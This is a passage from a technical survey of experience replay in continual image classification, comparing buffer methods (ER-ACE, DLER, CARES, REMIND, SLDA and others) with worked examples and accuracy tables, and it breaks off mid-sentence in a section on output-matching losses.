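A network that trains on the same few images hundreds of times can learn to recognise those images without getting better at the rest of their class. Caccia and colleagues looked for this by comparing the features of stored images with those of unseen images from the same class. Under plain replay, the two sets matched less closely the older the class was.

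Random alterations such as crops and flips make stored images harder to memorise, because the network never sees an image in quite the same form twice. This data augmentation raised the accuracy of plain replay on CIFAR-10 from 26.7% to 40.3% with 20 stored images per class, a larger improvement than many specialised methods achieve. It did not help on Mini-ImageNet, a harder set of 100 classes, perhaps because the network was less able to memorise its stored images.

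Replay can improve accuracy even when the network memorises the stored images. Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues found this in 2019 with as few as one stored image per class. In 2021 Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars reported that replay keeps the loss on old classes low but can lead the network to unstable solutions that generalise less well. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues discuss both findings in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (2025).

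The second weakness of plain replay is that the network sees more new images than images of any one old class. If it is learning the last ten of 100 classes, with ten new and ten stored images per step, each new class appears about once per step. The stored images are spread over all the classes seen so far, so an old class appears only about once in ten steps. Images that push an old class's score down therefore far outnumber those that push it up.

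### Changing the softmax for new images

ER-ACE, the method that Caccia and colleagues propose, stops new images from lowering the scores of old classes. It uses a different softmax for each kind of image:

$$L = \ell_{\text{all}}(\text{stored images}) + \ell_{\text{current}}(\text{new images})$$

ER-ACE computes the softmax for stored images over every class seen so far, but for new images it includes only the classes in the incoming batch. In the earlier example, three classes had probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the third was correct, so the full softmax gives the gradient (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). If the first class is old and the batch contains only the other two, ER-ACE rescales their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient becomes (0, 0.6, −0.6), which leaves the old class's score unchanged. The network learns to choose between old and new classes later, when the new images are replayed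 from the buffer.

Within 100 steps of new classes arriving, plain replay had moved the classifier's weight vectors for the first two CIFAR-10 classes far from the features of those classes, while ER-ACE kept them close. With 20 stored images per class and the same amount of computation, ER-ACE reached 42.6%, compared with 26.7% for plain replay. Data augmentation shrank the gap to about three points (43.4% against 40.3%), so a comparison without augmentation greatly overstates what the new softmax adds.

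At batch size one, ER-ACE's softmax for a new image covers only that image's class, so the loss is always zero. ER-ACE then learns only from the buffer, and an image that never enters the buffer, or is never drawn from it, has no effect on training. This may do only limited harm. When Caccia and colleagues streamed CIFAR-10 so that each batch of ten held only one class, the loss on new images was almost zero, yet ER-ACE still reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for plain replay. With five classes per batch, ER-ACE reached 44.5% and plain replay 34.4%. The five-class stream is also better mixed, so the difference between the two settings does not show how much accuracy ER-ACE loses by ignoring new images.

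*SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) goes further by using the separate softmaxes mentioned earlier, the one over old classes for stored images and the one over new classes for new images. It also guarantees stored images a minimum share of every batch and adds a distillation loss that works separately within each group of classes. It is designed for learners that can go over each group of classes many times.

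This gives the network no practice in choosing between old and new classes, so it can fail on the newest ones. On a CIFAR-10 stream, Caccia and colleagues found that SS-IL did worse than chance on the two classes it was currently learning. Unlike ER-ACE, SS-IL also needs the boundaries between groups of classes to be marked. But SS-IL outperformed plain replay even in the test in which every class appeared equally often, by 30.3% to 21.0% with 20 stored images per class. The imbalance therefore only partly explains why the network forgets under plain replay. New images also disrupt the old features, and separating the softmaxes limits that disruption.

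### Using memory only to constrain the gradient

A-GEM, which Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses stored images without training on them directly. It computes the gradient $g$ on the new images and the gradient $m$ on a sample of stored ones. If the two conflict, meaning that $g \cdot m$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part before taking the step:

$$u = g - \frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\,m$$

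It is a looser version of an earlier method that used a separate constraint for each old task. According to Ahn and colleagues, those constraints made new tasks harder to learn.

The two-image example suggests why the looser version may protect too little. At the start, the loss on $A$ has no gradient, so there is nothing to constrain, and the first step on $B$ lowers the output on $A$ to 0.25. At the second step, $g$ is (0.75, 0) and $m$ is (−0.75, −0.75). These conflict, so the formula gives $u = (0.375, -0.375)$. The weights move to (−0.44, 0.69), which improves the output on $B$ and leaves the output on $A$ at 0.25. The output on $A$ stays there from then on, because the constraint keeps the loss on old images from rising but does not require it to fall. Replay would have brought the output back to 1.

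### The methods side by side

Lin and colleagues compared these methods with their own, DLER, under the same conditions. They split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and trained a small ResNet-18 from random starting weights, with ten new and ten stored images per step. The table gives the final average accuracy over ten runs, each with its own random order of classes.

| Method | 100 stored images | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
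|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| A-GEM | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Plain replay | 9.0% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| SS-IL | 13.0% | 16.1% | 19.5% | 21.9% |
| ER-ACE | 12.1% | 15.7% | 19.7% | 23.1% |
| DLER | 14.4% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 25.1% |

The margins of error are between 0.2 and 1.2 points. With a buffer of 1,000 images, 2% of the training set, plain replay reaches three times the accuracy of a network without replay. Using the buffer better can help as much as enlarging it. ER-ACE with 500 images does better than plain replay with 1,000, and DLER with 500 about equals ER-ACE with 1,000.

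A-GEM does no better than a network without any memory, and a larger buffer makes no difference. We would expect this from the two-image example, but the example cannot show that the same mechanism operates in a ResNet.

Average accuracy hides how the methods divide their errors between old and new classes. In a separate test with 1,000 stored images and one more layer in the network, Lin and colleagues reported the two groups separately:

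| Method | Last ten classes | Earlier 90 classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 50.5% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| ER-ACE | 17.3% | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| DLER's scoring rule alone | 34.7% | 18.0% | 19.6% |

ER-ACE removes the recency bias, but it is only a third as accurate as plain replay on the newest classes. This barely lowers its average accuracy, because old classes outnumber the newest ones nine to one. Plain replay might be the better choice for the toy robot that has to use a new name right away.

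### DLER's two kinds of score

DLER gets its name, Dual-Logit Experience Replay, from using two ways to score a class. The usual score for class $i$ depends on the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature, and the angle $\theta_i$ between them. The cosine score keeps only the angle:

$$s_i^{\text{dot}} = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i + b_i, \qquad s_i^{\cos} = \gamma \cos\theta_i$$

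where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, usually 10. DLER trains on new images with cosine scores and on stored images with a weighted mix of both losses, and classifies test images with the usual score.

The gradient of the cosine score is at right angles to the weight vector, so a small training step on a new image can turn an old class's vector but cannot shorten it. Training on stored images with the usual score can lengthen it. Old classes therefore end up with longer vectors than new ones, which offsets the angles' bias toward new classes. Suppose an image of an old class has a cosine of 0.45 with its own class and 0.50 with a new class, so the new class scores higher on angle alone. If the old class's vector has length 2.5, the new one's has length 1.5, and the feature has length 1, the usual scores before adding $b_i$ are 1.125 for the old class and 0.75 for the new one.

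Lin and colleagues measured average lengths close to these in a network that learned CIFAR-100 in two halves with 5,000 stored images. Its accuracy was 30.9% on the old classes and 28.1% on the new ones, compared with 17.7% and 36.9% for plain replay. When they tested the same network with cosine scores, which ignore length, its accuracy on the old classes fell to 0.5%. The angles still strongly favoured the new classes, and the lengths had been offsetting that bias.

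DLER has two more parts: a loss that pulls the features of each class together, and its own rule for choosing which images to keep. The two scores account for most of its improvement over plain replay. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, plain replay with 4,000 stored images reached 12.7% accuracy, adding the two scores raised this to 18.9%, and the complete method reached 20.3%. With 400 stored images, the three results were 5.2%, 9.7% and 11.9%, so the other parts mattered more.

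The scores add almost no computation to plain replay, but the rule for choosing images adds much more. After every step, DLER runs all the stored images through the updated network to score them again. With a buffer of 1,000, that is 1,000 extra predictions for every ten new images, and at batch size one it would be 1,000 for every new image. An earlier version with the two scores but without the other parts reached 24.6% on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images. That is half a point below DLER, a difference within the margin of error, so the earlier version may be the better choice at batch size one.

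### Can a network forget even when it replays everything?

A buffer that held every past image would remove the problem of too few examples, but *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) proves that a network could still forget. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer that learns a series of yes-or-no tasks and trains at each stage on all the data so far. Recency bias between classes does not contribute to the forgetting, because each task has only its own two answers.

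In their model every image has two patches. One contains the feature that determines the answer, such as a wheel, and the other contains random noise. The network can get a training image right by learning the feature or by memorising that image's noise, but only the feature helps with new images. Which of the two happens for task $k$, after training up to task $m$, depends largely on the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\, A_{p,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

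Here $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the feature in task $p$, $A_{p,k}$ is the similarity between the features of tasks $p$ and $k$ (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated), and $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is roughly the size of the noise patch. Every task with a similar feature adds to the signal for task $k$. A task whose feature is twice as strong as task $k$'s, with a similarity of 0.3, contributes $2^3 \times 0.3 = 2.4$ times as much as task $k$ itself.

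If the ratio is high enough, the network still recognises task $k$ at the end, and may even learn it late after failing at first. In a lower range, the network can learn task $k$ but later do little better than guessing, even though it keeps training on all of that task's images. Its weights fit the noise in the accumulated images faster than they strengthen the feature. In a simulation with three weak and almost unrelated tasks, the network learned the first task and then forgot it. When the tasks were more similar, the later ones reinforced the first.

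This seems to conflict with Doan and colleagues' result that forgetting increases as tasks align. But in Ding and colleagues' model, a shared feature always indicates the same answer, so learning it again helps both tasks.

The theory also implies that tasks with strong features should come early, because learning them helps with later tasks whose features are weaker. But a program that learns from a stream can't choose the order in which new images arrive. It would also have a limited buffer and one pass over the data, whereas the proofs assume unlimited storage and many passes.

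### When replay increases forgetting

Replay with a small buffer can leave a network worse off than no replay. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove this for linear regression under conditions that look favourable. The data contain no noise, one set of weights fits all the tasks, and each task has too few independent examples to determine those weights alone. The model trains on each task until it fits it exactly, starting from the weights it learned on the previous task.

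A small example shows how the harm arises. Suppose a model has learned the inputs $x_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $x_2 = (1, 1, 1)$, and its weights differ from the correct ones by $(0, 1, -1)$. This difference doesn't affect the output for either input, so both outputs are right. The new task has one input, $x_3 = (0, 1, 0)$.

| Training on the new task | Remaining difference in the weights | Error on $x_1$ | Error on $x_2$ |
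|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ alone | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| $x_3$ with $x_2$ replayed | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Replay protects $x_2$ but moves part of the error to $x_1$, which is not in the buffer. Suppose ten earlier tasks all included $x_1$ and only one of them included $x_2$. The average squared error over those tasks is then 0.1 without replay and 0.25 with it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues show that, with the worst choice of tasks and stored example, replay can keep forgetting at a constant level when it would otherwise vanish as the number of tasks grows.

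Replay can also increase forgetting on average when the stored examples are chosen at random. The paper constructs pairs of tasks, close to each other, for which this happens even when the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. It also gives two conditions that rule out harm. The first is that the model would forget nothing without replay, as when the tasks are at right angles. The second, which applies to pairs of tasks and to results averaged over random correct weights, is that every angle between the sets of directions the tasks leave undetermined is at least 45 degrees. Other theoretical work, on tasks with random directions and the same correct weights, finds that more replay always reduces forgetting. The harmful cases therefore depend on a particular relation between tasks.

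Replay can also increase forgetting with real images. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and then 6s from 7s, and replaying even one stored image reduced forgetting. When the first task was 0 against 6 and the second 1 against 7, replaying a few images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suggest that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them is sensitive to which examples the network sees again. In another test, the second task used the same digits as the first, rotated by 45 degrees. Replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about three percentage points, while replaying a single 5 made almost no difference on average and often increased forgetting.

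These experiments used at most ten stored images. Lin and colleagues tested buffers of 100 images or more, and plain replay did better than no replay at every buffer size on all three datasets.

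## What should the memory keep?

When a buffer holds only a few images, whether replay helps can depend on which images it keeps, as it did with the rotated digits. Each image matters less in a larger buffer, but even a large buffer has to discard most of a long stream. A system that stores compressed features instead of pictures can fit almost a hundred times as many examples into the same space.

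### Reservoir sampling

Many replay methods choose at random, with an algorithm called reservoir sampling. For a buffer with room for $M$ images, it works as follows:

1. Store each of the first $M$ images.
2. When a later image, number $t$, arrives, draw a whole number $j$ from 1 to $t$, each equally likely.
3. If $j$ is at most $M$, put the new image in slot $j$ and discard the image that was there. Otherwise, discard the new image.

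After $t$ images, the buffer holds each of them with probability $M/t$. The newest image enters with exactly that probability. Suppose that the buffer held each earlier image with probability $M/(t-1)$ before the newest one arrived. A stored image loses its slot only if the program draws that slot's number, which has probability $1/t$. The chance that the buffer still holds an earlier image is therefore

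$$\frac{M}{t-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{M}{t-1}\cdot\frac{t-1}{t} = \frac{M}{t}$$

The statement is true at $t = M$, when the buffer holds every image seen so far, so it is true for every later $t$. The program doesn't need the length of the stream or the times when the classes change as inputs, and an image from the first class is as likely to be in the buffer as one from the last.

Even if every image has an equal chance of being kept, the memory can end up with no images from some classes. In a stream of 50,000 images split equally among 100 classes, each slot in the final buffer has a 0.99 probability of holding an image from outside a given class. The probability that a buffer of 200 images contains none from that class is therefore about $0.99^{200}$, or 0.13.

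| Buffer | Images per class, on average | Chance that a given class has none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

With 200 slots, about 13 of the 100 classes have no stored image, so replay cannot correct errors on them directly. With 1,000 slots, about one buffer in 250 would be missing one or more classes.

Reservoir sampling also reproduces the stream's proportions. If a class has only 50 of the 50,000 images, a 200-image buffer has an 82% chance of holding none of them.

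### Balancing the classes

A program with labels can avoid empty classes by giving each class an equal share of the buffer. REMIND stores every new example and, when the buffer is full, removes a random example from the class with the most. A program without labels has to use pseudo-labels to balance the buffer, even if it keeps only one image per class.

When the buffer is small and the stream is video, REMIND's rule fills the buffer with the last moments of the last clip. Suppose a class has two slots and its frames keep arriving. Every new frame enters the buffer, so an older frame has at most a two-thirds chance of surviving each arrival and less than a 2% chance of surviving ten. Running reservoir sampling separately within each class avoids this.

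Hayes and colleagues (2018) compared separate reservoirs with a queue, which always discards the oldest example of the class. On two sets of object videos, shown one class at a time with the frames in order, the reservoirs reached 85% of offline accuracy and the queue reached 71%. The queue did better when the images were shuffled (87% against 82%, averaged over three datasets). In a shuffled stream, the latest images are as varied as any others, and the queue's faster turnover probably gave the classifier a larger number of different examples to train on.

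*CARES*, from October 2026, measures how much it helps to store equal shares of each class when some classes are much rarer than others. Its main tests on CIFAR-100 use 20 groups of five classes and only 100 stored images. Each test image comes with its group label, so accuracy is far higher than in the class-incremental results above. On the uneven stream, where some classes were much rarer, random storage reached 44.7%, random storage with equal shares per class reached 52.9%, and the full CARES method reached 54.9%. When all classes were equally common, the three results were 59.0%, 59.5% and 61.5%. Equal shares therefore account for about four fifths of the method's gain over random storage on the uneven stream, and they require only counting labels.

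### Choosing images by what they do to the network

Random storage doesn't account for the fact that two nearly identical photographs are less useful than two different ones. Several older methods try to improve on it by using the network's gradients or losses to choose which images to keep.

Gradient-based sample selection (GSS) tends to keep images whose gradients point in different directions, on the assumption that the network learns the same thing from images with similar gradients.

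Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) changes which stored images the program replays, not which it keeps. It makes a trial update on the new images, checks how much the loss on a sample of stored images would rise, and replays those with the largest rise:

$$\ell(x_i;\, \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}) - \ell(x_i;\, \theta)$$

In the two-weight example, a trial step on $B$ raises the loss on $A$ from 0 to 0.28, so MIR would select $A$. But like plain replay, it would correct the damage only after the first step.

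Two later methods build on similar ideas. ASER chooses the stored images that would most help a nearest-neighbour classifier, preferring those near the boundary with new classes. GMED slightly alters the pixels of stored images so that the network is more likely to forget them, which makes replaying them harder practice.

All four appear in the November 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, under the same conditions as plain replay:

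| Method | CIFAR-100, 100 stored | CIFAR-100, 1,000 stored | Tiny ImageNet, 400 stored | Tiny ImageNet, 4,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 9.0% | 17.6% | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| GSS | 8.5% | 16.9% | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| MIR | 8.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| ASER | 7.5% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| GMED | 8.2% | 18.8% | 5.8% | 9.9% |

Plain replay lost to GMED in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and buffer size, to MIR in five, to GSS in two and to ASER in one. The largest gain was 1.9 points, for GMED on Mini-ImageNet, and most differences were within the margins of error. These methods also need extra gradient or loss calculations.

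Hayes and colleagues got similar results with REMIND. For storage, they tried a queue and a distance-based rule, and both did about as well as random replacement but took more computation. They also tried choosing which examples to replay by their distance from the new one, or by how often or how recently the program had replayed them, but none of these did better than a uniform random draw.

### DLER's storage rule

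DLER's rule for choosing images does better. It gives every class an equal quota and scores each image by how much more probability the network assigns to the correct class with the usual score than with the cosine score:

$$s(x,y) = \max\!\big(0,\; p_y^{\text{dot}}(x) - p_y^{\cos}(x)\big)$$

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.35, the image scores 0.25. A new image replaces the lowest-scoring stored image of its class only if it scores higher.

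Lin and colleagues added the parts of the rule one at a time on Tiny ImageNet, with the rest of the method unchanged:

| Storage rule | 400 stored | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 10.0% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Equal quotas | 10.2% | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Equal quotas and scores | 11.9% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 20.3% |

The full rule adds about two points with the two smaller buffers and less than one with the largest. Quotas alone add little because the classes in this stream are equally common.

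The rule favours images that the network already handles fairly well. In the 96 classes where the scores improved accuracy, the lowest-scoring images produced gradients about seven times as large as the highest-scoring ones. GSS, MIR and GMED select images that are unusual or at risk of being forgotten, while DLER's rule keeps images that clearly fit their class. That may be the better policy when a class has only two to twenty slots, because an unusual image is a poor guide to the rest of the class. But the score depends on DLER's two ways of scoring, so the gain may not carry over to other methods.

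### Covering the variety within a class

*CARES* leaves the changing network out of the decision. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen, computes a feature for every candidate image. The program divides the buffer equally among the classes and, within each class, looks for the set $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_i \max_{j \in S}\; s_j\, \text{sim}(h_i, h_j)$$

where $h_i$ is the feature of candidate $i$ and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. The sum is high when every candidate resembles at least one image in $S$. The weight $s_j$ is low for an image that is unusually far from its neighbours and also for one in an unusually crowded region.

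Suppose a class has four candidates. Three show a dog from the front and have similarity 0.9 to each other, while the fourth shows it from the side and has similarity 0.2 to the rest. If all the weights are 1, keeping two front views gives 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.1, and keeping one front view and the side view gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.8, so the program keeps one of each. If the fourth image is so isolated that its weight is only 0.1, perhaps because it is a mislabelled cat, the totals become 2.92 and 2.9, and the program keeps two front views.

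On CIFAR-100, choosing images by coverage within each class scored 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than balanced random storage. Adding the weights then changed the result by −0.2 to 1.5 points. These figures are averages over three runs, which varied by up to 1.6 points, so the weights may not help at all.

The gains were much larger on Tiny ImageNet with 200 stored images. CARES reached 49.5%, random storage 42.1% and the best rival 44.1%. With some labels deliberately wrong, the results were 49.4%, 37.1% and 40.7%. Part of this advantage may come from the frozen network that chose the images, because it had already learned Tiny ImageNet's classes from correctly labelled photographs in ImageNet.

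Without the hint about groups, CARES also does better than plain replay. On CIFAR-100, it reached 14.3% with 200 stored images and 25.2% with 2,000, compared with 11.7% and 20.8% for plain replay. It took less than half as long as the selection methods that rely on the learning network's gradients or losses. But it does not update the buffer after every image. New images first go into a temporary pool, which is not counted in the stated buffer size. In the CIFAR-100 tests with a buffer of 100 images, this pool held 200.

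A larger buffer helps far more than a better choice of images. In one set of CARES runs on CIFAR-100, increasing the buffer from 200 to 1,000 images raised accuracy without the hint from 9.8% to 19.9%. With the buffer fixed at 500, enlarging the candidate pool from 200 to 1,000 raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### When is a buffer too large to count?

If more space is so effective, a method can look good simply because its buffer holds much of the stream. Erden (2026), in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, raises this objection while comparing replay with a system that stores no images and doesn't learn by gradients. The stream had 1,000 handwritten digits, in blocks of five images of the same digit. In one version the ten digits came round in a fixed cycle, and in another each digit appeared in a single long run and never returned. The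 strongest replay method in the study, which also stores the network's earlier outputs as targets for distillation, gave these results:

| Order of the digits | 8 stored images | 80 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 79.7% | 91.1% |
| One run each | 26.9% | 75.4% |

The smaller buffer holds eight images, so at least two of the ten digits have no stored image. Erden's system, which stores no images, reached 87.4% on the first stream and 66.1% on the second. Both results fall between the two replay results for the same stream.

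Erden argues that the larger buffer is no longer a fair comparison. It holds 8% of the stream, and each update replays 80 old images beside five new ones, so about 94% of the images in an update are old. In Erden's view, this is close to ordinary training on a growing pool of images. Erden also notes that published tests on CIFAR-10 have used buffers of 0.4%, 1% and 10% of the training set, so 8% is high but within the usual range.

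The results support the objection for only one of the two streams. Ordinary training on 1,000 shuffled digits reached about 90% accuracy. Replay with 80 images matched that when the digits kept returning, but fell about 15 points short when each digit appeared in only one run. The order of the images still lowered accuracy considerably in the second stream, so the program still had the problem that replay is supposed to solve.

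The share of old images in each update is a weak test. A program that learns from one new image at a time and replays ten old ones has 91% old images in every update, and REMIND, which replays 50, has 98%. The new image can still count for half of the total loss, depending on how the program averages it.

The share of the stream that a buffer holds is more informative than the number of images in it. A buffer of 80 images would hold 8% of a stream of 1,000 images but only 0.08% of a stream of 100,000. Results from a short stream with a relatively large buffer are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform on a device that runs for months. REMIND is an extreme case. On ImageNet it stores examples of 75% of the training images, which is possible because each stored example is much smaller than an image.

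### Storing features

A colour image 224 pixels square takes about 150 kilobytes. A final feature of 2,048 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, at four bytes per number. ExStream, the method that Hayes and colleagues proposed in 2018, stores such features and saves more space by merging them. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and each slot holds a vector $w$ and a count $c$ of the examples it represents. When a new feature arrives and the class is full, the program merges the two closest vectors:

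$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{c_i w_i + c_j w_j}{c_i + c_j}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow c_i + c_j$$

Merging the two closest stored features frees a slot for the new one. For example, suppose features are single numbers and a class has three slots, with values 1, 2 and 10 and counts 1, 3 and 1. If a feature of 6 arrives, the program merges 1 and 2 into (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 1.75, with a count of 4, and stores 6 in the freed slot. Because the program merges only the closest pair, the feature from an unusual view, such as the 10, keeps its own slot.

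A simpler related method, online $k$-means, moves the nearest stored vector toward each new feature. On streams ordered by class, it reached 0.88 of offline accuracy, while storing random examples in the same number of slots reached 0.80. A merged vector evidently gives the classifier more information about a class than a single example does. But features from the end of the network can train only the classifier, so all the layers below it must stay fixed.

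### Compressed codes

REMIND stores features from an earlier layer of the network, so that several layers after it can keep learning. At that layer, a ResNet-18 represents an image as a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. REMIND splits each list of 512 numbers into 32 pieces of 16. It has a separate codebook of 256 typical pieces for each of the 32 places in the list, and it replaces each piece with the one-byte number of the nearest typical piece. An image then takes 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 bytes. In the 1.51 gigabytes that 10,000 raw images need, REMIND can store codes for 959,665 images.

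To replay an example, the program looks up the pieces, reassembles an approximate grid and trains the later layers on it. Hayes and colleagues measured what each part contributes on ImageNet, as a fraction of the accuracy of a network trained offline:

| Version | Score | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| REMIND | 0.855 | 1.51 GB |
| Room for every training image | 0.856 | 2.01 GB |
| Uncompressed features | 0.868 | 24.08 GB |
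| One code per grid position instead of 32 | 0.778 | 0.12 GB |
| No random crops or mixing of stored examples | 0.818 | 1.51 GB |

Compression lowers the score by only about one point, and freezing the early layers lowers it more. The network scored 0.929 when trained offline on all the data with only its last three layers free to change, so freezing accounts for about half of REMIND's shortfall. In this test, the frozen layers had learned from only the 100 classes used before the stream began.

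Talbot, Zawar and colleagues (2021), in *Tuned Compositional Feature Replays for Efficient Stream Learning*, changed how the codebook is trained. REMIND builds its codebooks by grouping similar pieces, which requires holding features from many training images in memory at once. Their system, CRUMB, has one codebook of 256 pieces and trains it by gradient descent, so that the pieces become useful for telling classes apart. In their ImageNet test, CRUMB had a peak memory use of 1.7 gigabytes and ran for 8 hours, compared with 44 gigabytes and 36 hours for REMIND. A method can therefore need far more memory than its finished buffer takes up.

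CRUMB's codes take 3.6% of the space of a raw image. Talbot and colleagues compared them with the same *number* of raw images, which gives the images about 28 times as much memory:

| Stream | CRUMB codes | Raw images |
|---|---|---|
| CORe50 (videos of household objects) | 76.8% | 67.0% |
| Toybox (videos of toys) | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| iLab (videos of toy vehicles) | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 44.3% |
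| ImageNet | 29.8% | 49.8% |

A code contains less information than the image, so the better results on video are surprising. Part of the reason may be that CRUMB also passes each new image through the codebook before the later layers learn from it. When the researchers trained those layers on the original features of new images instead, accuracy on CORe50 fell from 76.8% to 53.5%. The codebook seems to prevent the network from fitting details of nearly identical frames. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes to distinguish, the lost detail matters much more, and 20 points of accuracy is a lot to give up if memory is not the limiting factor.

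### Keeping only class statistics

A system can also keep no examples at all. Deep streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA), which Tyler Hayes and Christopher Kanan published in 2020, runs each image through a frozen network and updates two kinds of statistics. One is the average feature $\mu_k$ of each class. After $c$ images, a new feature $h$ changes it to

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \frac{c\,\mu_k + h}{c+1}$$

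The other is a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all the classes, which records how features vary around their class average. To classify an image, SLDA picks the class with the highest score

$$\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k$$

which amounts to choosing the nearest class average, with less weight on directions in which features vary a lot anyway. SLDA avoids gradient steps altogether. An image of a new class leaves the averages of old classes untouched, and each average comes out the same whatever order the images arrive in. For 1,000 classes and features of 512 numbers, the statistics take about 3 megabytes.

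The tests by Hayes and colleagues include all three kinds of storage, again as a fraction of offline accuracy:

| Method | What it keeps | What learns from the stream | ImageNet | CORe50, class by class, frames in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | nothing | last three layers | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| ExStream | merged features | classifier | 0.569 | 0.854 |
| SLDA | class averages and one covariance | the statistics | 0.752 | 0.959 |
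| REMIND | compressed codes | last three layers | 0.855 | 0.979 |

SLDA is hard to beat on CORe50, where the network started from weights pretrained on all of ImageNet. On the ImageNet stream, where the frozen layers had learned from only 100 classes, it fell ten points behind REMIND. If a good pretrained network is available and the new images resemble those it was trained on, the averages may be all the memory a system needs. SLDA would also be a natural baseline for CARES, which uses a strong frozen network only to choose images for a second network, because SLDA could classify directly with the frozen network's features.

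### When stored features go stale

ExStream, REMIND and SLDA all freeze the layers that produce what they store. If those layers kept learning, the stored features would go out of date. Suppose the network first gives a photograph of a cat the feature (1, 0), then gives it (0.6, 0.8) after more training. A memory that holds (1, 0) trains the classifier on a vector the network no longer produces for that photograph. Prototypes go out of date in the same way, and a running average becomes a mixture of features from different versions of the network. Storing raw images avoids the problem because the program recomputes their features at every replay.

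Semantic drift compensation, which Lu Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets the features move and then estimates where the old prototypes should have gone. It needs no old images. The program runs the images of the current classes through the network before and after training on them, which gives features $h_i$ and $h_i'$. It then moves each old prototype $\mu$ by a weighted average of those changes:

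$$\hat\mu = \mu + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(h_i' - h_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - \mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight $w_i$ is largest for images whose old features were close to the prototype, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance.

The method assumes that features near the prototype all shift by about the same amount in the same direction. If every feature moves by (1, 0), the estimate is exact. But suppose that training doubles every feature, so an old prototype at (3, 0) should move to (6, 0). If the current images had features (1, 1) and (1, −1), those features move by (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both are equally far from the prototype, so the method gives them equal weight and estimates a shift of (1, 0). It therefore moves the prototype to (4, 0), a third of the way to its correct position.

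Learnable drift compensation, which Alex Gomez-Villa and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the average with a function $p$ that the program fits to the same pairs of features:

$$\min_p \sum_i \lVert p(h_i) - h_i' \rVert^2, \qquad \hat\mu = p(\mu)$$

In the example, $p$ has to send (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (1, −1) to (2, −2). The only matrix that does this doubles every vector, so it correctly moves the prototype to (6, 0). A fitted map can therefore follow stretching and rotation as well as shifts, but it still relies on the new images to estimate how the old classes moved. If the only current image had the feature (1, 1), many matrices would fit it and put the prototype in different places. With features of 512 numbers, the program needs at least 512 sufficiently varied images to determine the matrix.

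Both methods suit a program that can keep a whole group of images, or a copy of the old network, until it finishes training on the group. On a stream with one new image per update, the program has only one pair of features at each step, and that pair is misleading. The update was meant to change the output for that image, so the image's feature has probably moved more than the features of old classes have. A small set of raw images that the program never trains on would give a better estimate, but it would take up some of the storage that prototypes were meant to save.

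## How do semantic-consistency losses limit drift, and what do they cost?

Drift compensation lets the network change and then estimates where the old features went. A semantic-consistency loss acts earlier, by adding a penalty for the change while the network trains. The name covers several losses, which hold different things in place:

| Loss | What it holds in place | What it leaves free | What the program keeps |
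|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | class scores or probabilities | feature changes that do not affect the scores | an old copy of the network, or old scores |
| Feature matching | each image's feature | the classifier | an old copy of the network, or old features |
| Similarity preservation | which images have similar features | changes that move all the features together | stored images |
| Momentum distillation | outputs, compared with a slowly averaged copy | gradual change | the averaged copy |

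A network's internal responses can change while its performance stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) uses "representational drift" only for this case, and calls the change forgetting if performance also falls. Here "drift" covers both cases, so a loss that prevents drift may be preventing a harmless change.

### Matching old outputs

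Li and Hoiem proposed the best-known version in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016). Before the network trains on a new group of images, the program runs those images through it and records the outputs for the old classes. During training, it penalises departures from that record:

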